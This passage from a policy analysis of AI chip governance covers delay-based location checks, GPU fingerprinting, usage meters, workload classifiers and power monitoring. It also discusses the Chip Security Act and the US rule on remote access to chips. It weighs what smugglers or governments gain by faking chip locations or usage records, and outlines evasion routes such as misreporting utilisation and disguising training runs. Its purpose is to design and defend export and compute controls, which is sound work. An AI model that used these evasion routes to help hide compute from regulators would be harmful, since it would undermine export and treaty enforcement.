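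Total capacity also matters because chips can be reassigned quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, a model that showed early signs of critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. This is evidence from one week at one company, but it suggests that a rule against one use will mostly move chips to another unless it covers both. Chips bought to serve customers could similarly be moved to research or military work.

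Some recent proposals therefore regulate research compute as a whole. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers move compute from research that makes AI more capable to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Scher and Thiergart (2024) focused on pre-training but warned that agreements might later have to focus on inference or post-training.

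### What each function can do about each use

**Location verification** treats all five uses alike, because a chip at a permitted address raises no alarm whatever it is running.

**Usage metering** is best suited to pre-training, because the rules on large training runs set their thresholds in FLOP. It is much less informative about inference. An agent doing AI research and a chatbot helping a customer write software can perform nearly identical arithmetic, so even an accurate meter records only how much computation the chip did, not its purpose.

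Finding out what the compute was used for requires checking the developer's own records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies report their compute by use and that outside auditors check the reports. Some work will be hard to classify. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July. If compute advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also prefer to count too much as capability work, since companies would have a reason to relabel it. Chip meters could still help the auditors by providing a total that the reported uses must add up to. Lifland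 worries most about prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors, and a block of unaccounted-for chip-hours would be a sign of it.

**Workload licensing** is the only one of the four functions that can stop every use, so it is a strong defence against a smuggler. It is weak against a licensed cloud company that rents its chips to a military, because offline licensing counts the work a chip does without identifying what it is. A licence restricted to certain kinds of work could close this gap, but the chip would have to distinguish between them, which is difficult with inference.

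**Cluster-size limits** obstruct pre-training unless the owner can split the run across clusters, but they don't affect most inference. Scher and Thiergart describe a pod of 128 chips whose outside connection can carry the text a model produces but not training updates. An owner with 1,000 such pods could serve customers, run agents or analyse intercepted messages on all 128,000 chips. In reinforcement learning, the limit slows updates to the model but has little effect on generating the attempts it learns from. Agents could work freely inside pods, but the limit would obstruct their largest experiments.

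The table assumes that each function works as intended and that the other three are absent. It also assumes that the chips are somewhere they shouldn't be and that the issuer has withheld their licence. If the chips have a valid general licence, every "blocks" in the licensing column becomes "does nothing" until the licensed amount runs out.

| Use | Location verification | Usage metering | Workload licensing | Cluster-size limit |
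|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a frontier model | Reveals the place | Reveals a run above the threshold | Blocks | Blocks, unless the owner can split the run across pods |
| Reinforcement learning and synthetic data | Reveals the place | Reveals the amount of work, not its purpose | Blocks | Partly blocks reinforcement learning, does nothing about synthetic data |
| Agents for AI research | Reveals the place | Reveals the amount of work, not its purpose | Blocks | Does nothing about the agents, blocks their largest experiments |
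| Commercial services | Reveals the place | Reveals the amount of work, not its purpose | Blocks | Does nothing |
| Military, cyber or surveillance work | Reveals the place | Reveals the amount of work, not its purpose | Blocks | Does nothing |

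## What does an attacker gain by faking a chip's location?

A location check only reveals where a chip is, so an attacker who fakes the result has only hidden a move. The value of hiding it depends mostly on what officials would have done if they had known the chip's true location, and on whether the attacker could have got the same computing power without moving any chips.

### How a reply time becomes a distance

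*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains why GPS is poorly suited to locating chips. Satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them for about $200. IAPS prefers delay-based verification, which times the chip's signed replies. A server called a landmark sends the chip a challenge and checks the signature on the reply to confirm whose key produced it. The landmark then multiplies half of the round-trip time by the speed of the signal to get the greatest distance at which the chip could be. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of the resulting circles.

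Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so IAPS writes the maximum distance in kilometres as *D* = 200*T*, where *T* is the one-way travel time in milliseconds.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply 8 milliseconds after sending its challenge. *T* is then 4, so the chip is at most 800 kilometres away. Hainan, the island off China's south coast, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland, which is farther away. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur then gets a reply in 1 millisecond, the chip is within 100 kilometres of that city.

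An attacker can easily slow a reply down, but that only makes the chip look farther away. Making it look nearer is harder, and the difficulty depends on the signal speed the verifier assumes. Some private links are faster than the ordinary internet, and radio signals travel at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres per second. At that speed, the 8-millisecond reply could have come from 1,200 kilometres away. If the verifier assumes the fibre speed, an attacker with an unusually good connection could keep the chip up to 400 kilometres farther away than the verifier calculates.

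Using the vacuum speed removes that room but makes honest owners' chips more likely to fail the check, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In one of IAPS's examples, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres, although the cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. After some experiments with real reply times, IAPS expected that the check would often fail to show that honest owners' chips were close enough, perhaps more than half the time. A high rate of false alarms helps smugglers, because officials who see hundreds of these chips fail have little reason to investigate one more failure.

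The check is therefore better at ruling out a distant country than at finding a building. That is precise enough for much of export control, but not near a border. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, a difference of 1 millisecond in round-trip time. An owner who moved a chip between them might stay within the permitted range without tampering with anything.

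### When a key can be used away from its chip

The timing of a reply locates the key that signed it, so the scheme fails if someone can use that key away from its chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes this as a real weakness because Nvidia's protection against physical attacks is limited. The same key may also serve other functions, which would make it a more valuable target.

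*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's existing identity checks can establish which device is responding and what firmware it runs, but not where the machine is. It also cites earlier work showing that people can evade delay-based location checks when they have a reason to.

Tee and Happel propose to identify the chip by its physical peculiarities instead of its key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model. Their program makes a GPU's processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs between GPUs, so a record of that order serves as a fingerprint. Each challenge includes a number, called a seed, that changes the race, so an owner can't store one answer and reuse it. The chips would run the same races before sale to give the verifier records to compare against.

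They tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200s, running the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. They added eight of the ten runs to the register and used the other two to test whether they could identify the chip. A single test run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%).

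These are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips form only 276 pairs that the program might confuse, while a fleet of 100,000 forms about 5 billion. Tee and Happel say they would need to test more chips and seeds, and to find out whether fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use. They would also need to show that nobody can simulate a chip well enough to answer in its place.

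Timing could be an even bigger problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, whereas a location check depends on milliseconds. If the running time varies by 1%, or an attacker finds a way to finish 1% sooner, the 29-millisecond difference corresponds to 2,900 kilometres in fibre. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time has to be consistent and hard to shorten, but their tests measured identification rather than location. For now, the method could help show that a particular chip still exists and remains under its owner's control. Using it to show which country the chip is in would require much tighter control over timing.

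### What a false location is worth

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, points out that a chip with a location check still works after it is moved. US officials also can't seize it from a data centre in China. A false report therefore gains the buyer almost nothing for chips that have already arrived, but the buyer does gain from it on later shipments.

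Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smuggled chips usually pass through a shell company or distributor in a third country, like the 2,400 that went through Malaysia. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion in total, or roughly $36,000 to $50,000 each.

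Suppose a route delivers 500 chips a month, and each is worth $20,000 more to the smuggling network than its best alternative. Suppose also that true location reports would lead officials to close the route after 2 months, while false ones would keep it open for 14. Faking the reports would then gain the network 12 months of deliveries, or 6,000 chips, for a total of $120 million. But the network would have to fake the locations of all 7,000 chips delivered over the 14 months, so the gain is only about $17,000 per chip. If the attack costs more than that per chip, the extra deliveries alone don't justify it.

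Avoided penalties add to this figure, mainly for intermediaries. A buyer in China may not care whether the US government finds out about the chips, but a distributor in Singapore can lose its supplier or go to prison. Transformer reports that Singapore charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips smuggled to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. IAPS classes international shell companies as covertly adversarial because they want to avoid being caught. A location check can therefore deter intermediaries even if it does not deter the buyers they supply.

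A smuggler could also just let the chip stop responding to location checks, which takes no effort and doesn't affect how well the chip computes. Faking a location gains the smuggler more than this only if there are consequences when a chip stops responding.

Officials can't assume that every silent chip has been diverted. Some chips are broken or in storage, and others are at secure sites with no internet connection. If 500 of a distributor's 10,000 chips are silent in an ordinary month, a smuggler who diverts another 50 might never attract attention. A diversion of 2,400 chips, like the Malaysian shell company's, would stand out, but someone would have to be counting the silent chips and be prepared to act.

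A seller could stop supplying any customer that can't account for chips that don't answer location checks. Smugglers would then lose their supply almost as surely if their chips didn't answer as if the chips truthfully reported being in China, so they would have a reason to pay for false answers. The rule would therefore make the location check more useful but also mean that it needs better protection. If an issuer renewed operating licences only for chips that proved their location, a false answer would also keep the chips running.

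### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act comes close to making location checks compulsory but leaves the consequences of a failed check to people. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted by Rehman, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips within a year of the act becoming law. An earlier version gave 180 days, according to Transformer. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable, using techniques that are feasible on the day the act becomes law. Read literally, the feasibility condition would exclude a method like fingerprinting, which nobody has yet shown to work at scale.

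Rehman objects that if Commerce chose periodic audits instead of location checks, the text wouldn't require random inspections, so an owner who knew when the auditors were coming could prepare for them. If Commerce relied on audits alone, smugglers would have no chip function to defeat, so the chip's security would matter very little.

The bill's supporters also emphasise a limit on what it can require. In the text the CAIS Action Fund quotes, nothing in the act requires mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as kill switches and geofencing. This clause prevents anyone from reading the act as requiring a kill switch, but by itself it does not stop a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily or Congress from requiring one in another law. It is therefore narrower than the Fund's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

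With this clause, location verification under the act remains a reporting function, and the reports would go to companies first. The Fund says companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It offers this as a reassurance about privacy, but the extra step also adds a delay. The same page quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. A smuggler has less need to fake a chip's location if the company is slow to tell the authorities where the chip is.

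The act is likely to become law soon, because it is due to be included in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. In early December 2026 Eastland reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that the final negotiations had changed the act very little. The limit on kill switches may well have survived, but congressional leaders had not yet released the final text.

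### What location cannot show

A chip in Malaysia can serve a customer in Beijing over the internet while reporting its location truthfully. Selling remote access this way was a large business before November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced chips rented time on them in nearby countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. It adds that there was little reason to smuggle chips into China when selling computing time to China appeared to be legal.

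A new US rule now restricts this. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule concerns companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Anyone sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, a "significant" amount of computing to these companies. BIS says it wants to stop the companies from using US chips to train and run models that could support weapons development, cyber-espionage or disinformation.

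The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, added up across all the chips in a group. A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 15,832. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s would exceed the limit. With Nvidia's newer B300, 223 would be enough.

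This limit is low compared with what frontier training needs. At 35% of their top speed, 758 H100s would take more than 14 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. They could still run about 75 to 750 agents at once, at one to ten chips per agent. The rule therefore restricts a good deal of inference as well as training.

Linked data centres count together towards the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that facilities are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the threshold by spreading one large cluster over several buildings. A customer that rents smaller amounts from unconnected providers might stay below it at each, but would then struggle to use all the chips for one training run.

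The owner or operator of a data centre that bought its chips to serve local customers must also apply for a licence if the data centre later starts providing a significant amount of computing to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

**Commercial recommender systems** are exempt because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Providers must file a report to use the exemption. Neither a location check nor a count of operations would show whether a chip was running a recommender system, so enforcement will depend on the provider's records.

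The rule works mainly through exporters, who must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers and whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the forbidden use unless the exporter can resolve the doubt. Holland & Knight adds that the control covers indirect access, such as when a customer in a third country trains models for a Chinese company.

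BIS combined this with a new licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers diversion likely. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule also tightens controls on foreign factories that make advanced chips and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

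Chinese companies can still rent computing from data centres inside the United States. National Law Review points out that the rule doesn't cover this, since nobody has exported those chips. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a separate bill to give it the authority to control this. BIS now says that a 2023 rule already required a licence where a covered company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing. The defence bill may settle part of the dispute. Eastland reports that it contains another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, which is also meant to keep Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips in overseas data centres.

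### How legal rental changes the gain

Renting is a workaround, so it belongs in *V*(∅), the value of the attacker's best plan when every function still works. Suppose a Chinese company wants to use 5,000 H100s for a year. Smuggled chips would be worth $100 million to it if they went undetected, and renting the same number in Malaysia would be worth $85 million. As long as renting is legal, faking the location of smuggled chips gains the company only $15 million, or $3,000 per chip.

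After the rule takes effect, the company can rent about 750 of the chips from one provider without the provider needing a licence. In proportion, this access is worth about $13 million. The gain from smuggling with a false location rises to $87 million, or $17,400 per chip. If faking a location costs $5,000 per chip, the attack would lose money before 19 November 2026 and be very profitable afterwards.

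| Legal options open to the company | Best plan without tampering | Gain from a false location | Gain per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent all 5,000 chips abroad | $85 million | $15 million | $3,000 |
| Rent 750 chips from each of four unconnected providers | $51 million | $49 million | $9,800 |
| Rent 750 chips from one provider | $13 million | $87 million | $17,400 |

The numbers are invented, and they leave out the cost of developing the attack and any penalty. The calculation also assumes that smaller blocks of chips are worth as much per chip as one large cluster, which is roughly true of inference but not of training. The increase is largest if the company has no other way to get the computing power. If an American provider were willing to rent it all 5,000 chips, the gain would fall back to about $15 million.

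Chinese buyers are losing other legal ways to get chips. According to Eastland, Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China under licence, and the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of its more advanced Blackwell chips there for at least 18 months. Each restriction makes a smuggled chip more valuable compared with the alternatives. The gain from faking a location has already risen, but Commerce would have a year after the Chip Security Act becomes law to require a location-verification mechanism.

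Closing the rental route can still be worthwhile, because even a perfect location check protects very little if a Chinese developer can get nearly everything it wants by renting. But officials who close the rental route should expect more attacks on the location check and more attempts to rent through front companies. More secure chips would not help against a front company, because it falsifies the customer's identity.

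### Fleet Intelligence and the argument over tracking

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it was expanding its compliance programmes to strengthen oversight of how its technology is sold, deployed and accessed. Nvidia says it requires neoclouds outside the US to install its free monitoring software "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

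TechRadar reports that the software will let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, but it has not said what will happen to a provider that refuses to cooperate. Without a penalty, a provider may still find it easier to refuse than to fake a location. The software also covers only about 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the estimated 140,000 smuggled to China in 2024 alone. The requirement affects cloud providers that want to keep doing business with Nvidia, but it could easily miss a shell company that buys from a reseller and then disappears.

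The announcement came during a crisis over Nvidia's export compliance. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, is accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. The allegations added to pressure in Congress for tighter controls.

Supporters of compulsory tracking argue that it is cheap and would allow more exports. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Another IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, makes that look optimistic: 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Both figures are tiny compared with a smuggling trade worth billions, and the demonstration on H100s used existing Google servers as landmarks. The CAIS Action Fund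 also argues that if officials can check where chips are, they have less reason to restrict sales to whole countries.

In a 2025 letter, industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. The CAIS Action Fund replies that Nvidia has called software-based location checks technically feasible, and that the checks can't be proven at global scale if that proof is required before they are deployed. Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds has since weakened the claim that tracking can't be done.

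A location check that works with cooperative customers is not necessarily secure against a smuggler. The Fund says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles. That distance corresponds to less than 1 millisecond of round-trip time in fibre, so this accuracy would need landmarks close to the data centre and very direct connections. IAPS puts the accuracy at about 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method and conditions, and warns that moderately and highly capable attackers could manipulate delay-based checks. A software update can catch careless smugglers fairly soon, but it would not protect the device key from an attacker with a laboratory.

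The industry also objects that foreign customers may see any tracking as a step towards remote control. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. If enough buyers turned to Huawei, the US would lose sales and its location checks would cover fewer of the world's chips. That risk is limited while Huawei remains far behind in quality and scale, as Transformer reported in 2025. If Chinese chips improved, the risk would grow, and attackers would gain less from faking an American chip's location because buyers could get similar computing from chips that no US rule covers.

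## What does an attacker gain by falsifying usage records?

Like a false location, a false usage record helps an attacker hide a violation but provides no extra computing power. The value of hiding it depends on which rule the attacker broke. A false record can understate how much work the chips did or describe forbidden work as permitted, and these two kinds of falsification call for different checks.

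### What a chip can count

O'Gara and colleagues list quantities that a chip could count and the kinds of work each one indicates. The last column of the table below adds what a verifier still wouldn't know.

| Quantity | What it reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip was running | How much arithmetic it did in each cycle |
| Arithmetic operations | How much matrix multiplication the chip did | Which model the work was for, and why |
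| Memory traffic | Movement of model weights, intermediate results and data | Whether the model was learning or answering questions |
| Traffic between chips | Whether chips worked together on one job | Whether the job was training or inference with a large model |
| Traffic with the host computer | Loading of data and saving of copies of the model | How much computation happened in between |
| Energy | How hard the hardware worked | What it worked on |

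If a chip can securely count only one thing, clock cycles are a good choice, because they are easy to track, relatively hard to tamper with and roughly proportional to the work done. Counting several quantities makes it harder to keep a false record consistent. For example, a chip that reports very little arithmetic but heavy memory traffic and high energy use would attract attention.

The H100's existing performance counters cover most of these quantities, but users can reset them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone with full control of the host computer can also forge or suppress the readings. Detailed readings are also slow to collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a monitoring system that adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time because it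 relies on a debugging tool. Simple readings such as power and temperature add almost no overhead.

A secure meter would need a count that only goes up and that survives a loss of power. Preserving the count through a power loss is hard because the permanent memory that holds it wears out if the chip writes to it constantly. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour and adding a capacitor that stores enough energy to save the latest count if the power fails.

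### From a signed count to the size of a run

Before any measurement starts, the chip creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private one and shares the public one with the verifier. When a report is due, a protected part of the chip reads the meter and signs the count with the private key, and the verifier checks the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows which chip's key signed the count and that nobody changed it afterwards, but the count can still be wrong, because a secure signing module will produce a valid signature for a corrupted number.

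The verifier then has to add up the counts from every chip that took part. This requires knowing which chips were connected, because otherwise the developer could report only some of them. If the chips count arithmetic operations, the total is a simple sum. If they count only running time, the verifier has to estimate the total operations, *C*:

*C* = *n* × *t* × *r* × *u*

Here *n* is the number of chips, *t* is the running time in seconds, *r* is a chip's top speed in operations per second, and *u* is the share of that speed the chip reached. An H100's top speed is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If 10,000 of them run for 100 days at 35% of that speed, they perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, three times the EU's threshold.

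The developer knows *u* much better than the verifier does. If it claimed that the chips had reached only 10% of their top speed, the same running time would give 8.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is under the threshold, even with accurate clocks. The claim would look plausible if the developer described the work as reinforcement learning, for which Denain and Wu assume 5–20%. A secure count of arithmetic operations would expose the false claim.

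### How much has to vanish

To report a run of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as below 10<sup>25</sup>, the developer has to remove more than two-thirds of the work from the record. For a run of size *C* and a threshold *T*, the developer has to remove a share of at least 1 − *T*/*C*. The table applies this to three runs, each lasting 100 days at 35% of the chips' top speed. The last column assumes that the falsified records show none of the run's work. If they show some, the developer has to falsify the records of more chips.

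| Size of the run | H100s used | Share that has to vanish | Fewest chips with false records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3,700 | 9% | 330 |
| 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10,000 | 67% | 6,700 |
| 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 90,000 | 96% | 87,000 |

So a developer slightly over the limit can hide the excess by compromising a few hundred chips, while one far over it has to compromise nearly all of them. This assumes that each chip signs its own count. If the verifier instead accepts one total from the developer's server, the developer only has to falsify that total.

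Large fleets make concealment easier. A developer with a million H100s has 2.4 billion chip-hours in 100 days. An undercount of 5% would hide 120 million of them, enough for five runs of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A check that is accurate to within 5% may therefore be good enough for a small data centre but nearly useless for a leading developer.

### Saving compliance costs or gaining a secret lead

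Under the EU AI Act, a company whose model is above the threshold has extra duties, including risk assessment, mitigation and the reporting of serious incidents. A company that hides the run saves the cost of these duties, or avoids a fine if it has already neglected them. If this is worth $10 million, the gain is about $1,500 for each of the 6,700 chips with false records, before subtracting the cost of developing the attack and the expected penalty.

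At present even that gain doesn't require tampering, because regulators rely on developers' own figures and a dishonest company can write down a smaller number. It would gain from defeating a meter only once a regulator required signed counts. A company also usually wants to sell its model, and customers and competitors may question the declared compute if the model performs far better than that figure suggests.

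A treaty cap is different because the signatories stop at the limit, so a government that secretly exceeds it could get a model that its rivals have agreed not to build. The government also doesn't have to release the model. If the lead is worth $1 billion, falsifying the records gains the government about $149,000 per chip, a hundred times what the company gains.

That figure assumes that the government can't train the model any other way. If it could buy 10,000 undeclared chips for $50,000 each, it would pay at most $500 million to falsify the records of its declared chips, and the gain would fall to about $75,000 per chip. The security a meter needs under a treaty therefore depends partly on how easily a government can get undeclared chips.

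### Telling training from other work

Workload classification uses measurements of a chip or cluster to work out what kind of job it is running. It could catch a developer that admits its chips were busy but describes a training run as inference or weather simulation.

Early results came from cooperative settings. Ansari describes classifiers that used measurements such as power consumption, network traffic and memory use to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that nobody had yet systematically tested such classifiers on deliberately disguised workloads.

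Rahman and Tajdari published such a test in June. They recorded nine simple readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, or about 117 GPU-hours. Over five rounds, they devised 20 families of disguise for training jobs, retraining the classifier each round to recognise the new ones. They also tested the classifier on each family after training it only on the others, to simulate an attacker using a disguise the classifier had not seen.

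The classifier was 98.2% accurate overall. On families it was not trained on, it averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% when the test included disguises by attackers who had studied earlier versions of the classifier. Detection stayed below 90% for five of the 20 families, and accuracy on the hardest workloads ranged from 43% to 87%. At 43%, an attacker with the right disguise evades detection more than half the time. Longer monitoring might not help much, since a disguise that works once will probably work again.

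The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of runs that weren't training. In a data centre with 100,000 chips doing only inference, that could mean 3,000 chips under suspicion at any moment. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce this number, but more training would go unnoticed.

These tests also assume that the readings are true. Rahman and Tajdari state that if the suspected evader owns the hardware, the chip needs protection against the owner altering the readings or replacing them with invented ones. Classification therefore can't replace a secure meter, though it can make one more useful.

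### Measuring a chip that nobody trusts

Monfared and colleagues assume the opposite, that neither the GPU nor its host computer is trustworthy. Their verifier sends the GPU a task of known difficulty and times the answer, instead of reading a counter. A GPU that is secretly busy with other work will answer late.

They designed four such tests.

- *Parallel puzzles* require many guesses at once and keep the chip's general processing units and memory busy.
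- *Sequential puzzles* consist of steps that have to follow one another, so extra processors can't shorten them. Their timing is more predictable.
- *Matrix puzzles* use the tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI models.
- *Memory tests* check whether a large block of random data is still in the GPU's own fast memory.

On Nvidia's older T4, running a language model slowed the answers to the parallel and sequential puzzles, and larger models slowed the parallel ones more. The matrix puzzles showed a similar effect on an H100.

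The memory test gave the clearest results. Monfared and colleagues stored 60 gigabytes of data in an H100's memory and requested a calculation that read it in an unpredictable order. In 550 measurements, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had been moved to the host computer's memory. A language model with 72 billion parameters was too big to share the GPU with the test data, so part of the data moved out and the delay revealed the model's presence.

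The puzzles increased power consumption and slowed legitimate work when they ran continuously. The memory test had no noticeable effect on either, because its challenges came at random moments within a two-minute period, but it permanently occupied most of the GPU's memory. The owner of a busy chip needs that memory, so the test would probably suit chips that their owner has declared idle better than chips doing declared work.

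Monfared and colleagues did not calculate false-alarm or miss rates, and they don't claim that the tests prove what a GPU computed. A late answer shows that something else was using the chip, but not how many operations it performed, so a verifier can't compare the result with a threshold. For now, the method is better at contradicting a claim that a chip was idle than at measuring a training run.

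### Power meters and chip registries

An attacker who controls all the chips still has to power them. The example run used 24 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw one kilowatt more when busy than when idle, the run needs 24 million extra kilowatt-hours. A record that hides two-thirds of the work would account for only 8 million of these, leaving 16 million unexplained on the electricity meter. The developer can't easily hide that gap by calling the chips idle, but it can claim they were serving customers.

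Power readings may also help detect such false descriptions. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and exchanging results, so the data centre's power consumption rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. The meter can be outside the developer's control and needs to take only two readings a second.

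In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective of eight ways of hiding the rhythm concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a full day, with false alarms in 0.1% of runs.

In small training experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. If that held for the example run, the developer would need 22 to 64 million more chip-hours, which would cost about $34 million to $190 million at $1.50 to $3 each. That is far more than the $10 million the company saves by hiding the run. A government seeking a lead worth $1 billion could still afford it, but the run would take 193 to 367 days on the same 10,000 chips, giving inspectors more time to detect it.

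All the power data came from a model, not a real data centre. The main job accounted for 90% of the AI workloads' peak power, so the results may not apply to a run hidden in a small part of a much larger site. The method also detects a rhythm that training shares with some other work. Kimpson and colleagues report earlier work in which a current probe attached to a GPU's power cables distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) continues this approach with measurements from an Nvidia H200. Such probes give a much more detailed signal, but inspectors would need access to each board.

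Another check is a chip registry, which gives each advanced chip a unique identity and records where it goes from the factory until its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Multiplying the number of registered chips by the hours in a month gives the total chip-hours that the usage records must cover. Ansari considers registries feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories made such advanced chips in 2023.

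Inspectors could also rerun samples of the declared work. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 chips gives false descriptions for 16 million of its 240 million chip-hours. About 7% of the descriptions would be false, so rerunning 50 randomly chosen chip-hours would find at least one false entry about 97% of the time. Scher and Thiergart warn that rerunning the work requires a data centre that both sides trust with their secrets, which may be hard to arrange between rival governments.

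### Undeclared chips and divided work

Meters and power readings at declared sites reveal nothing about chips elsewhere. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which aims to prove that a declared cluster ran no undeclared work, explicitly leaves undeclared computing resources to others. A registry can show that chips are missing but not what they are doing, and it doesn't help with chips made before it existed.

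A developer can also split a run across several cloud providers, which would have to share information to see the whole run. Ansari describes a proposal for the providers to track each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a limit, without seeing the customer's code or data. As with a run split across pods, the developer gains little if training works poorly over slow connections.

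A company can stay below a usage threshold without falsifying records by fine-tuning a model that someone else has openly released. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model and typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train it. Because the rule counts only the company's own usage, the company can gain a capable system while its record stays far below the threshold. A more secure meter would not prevent this, because the company's actual usage is low.

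### Is tamper evidence enough?

Tamper evidence suits usage records better than most other governance functions, because an attacker falsifies records to keep its usage secret. An owner who doesn't mind discovery could simply stop reporting, so it has little reason to falsify a count unless the false count also keeps a licence from running out. The owners most likely to falsify records are therefore those whom a later inspection can deter.

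Physical tampering on this scale would also be easy to find. If a developer altered 6,700 of its 10,000 chips, an inspector who opened three at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one altered chip. But inspectors can find tampering this way only if it leaves physical traces. Resetting an ordinary performance counter leaves none, so existing counters would need protection against software attacks before tamper evidence could help.

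Yearly inspections of tamper-evident chips could well be enough to enforce a domestic reporting duty. If an inspection reveals a hidden run six months after it ended, the regulator can still fine the company and make it carry out the risk assessment.

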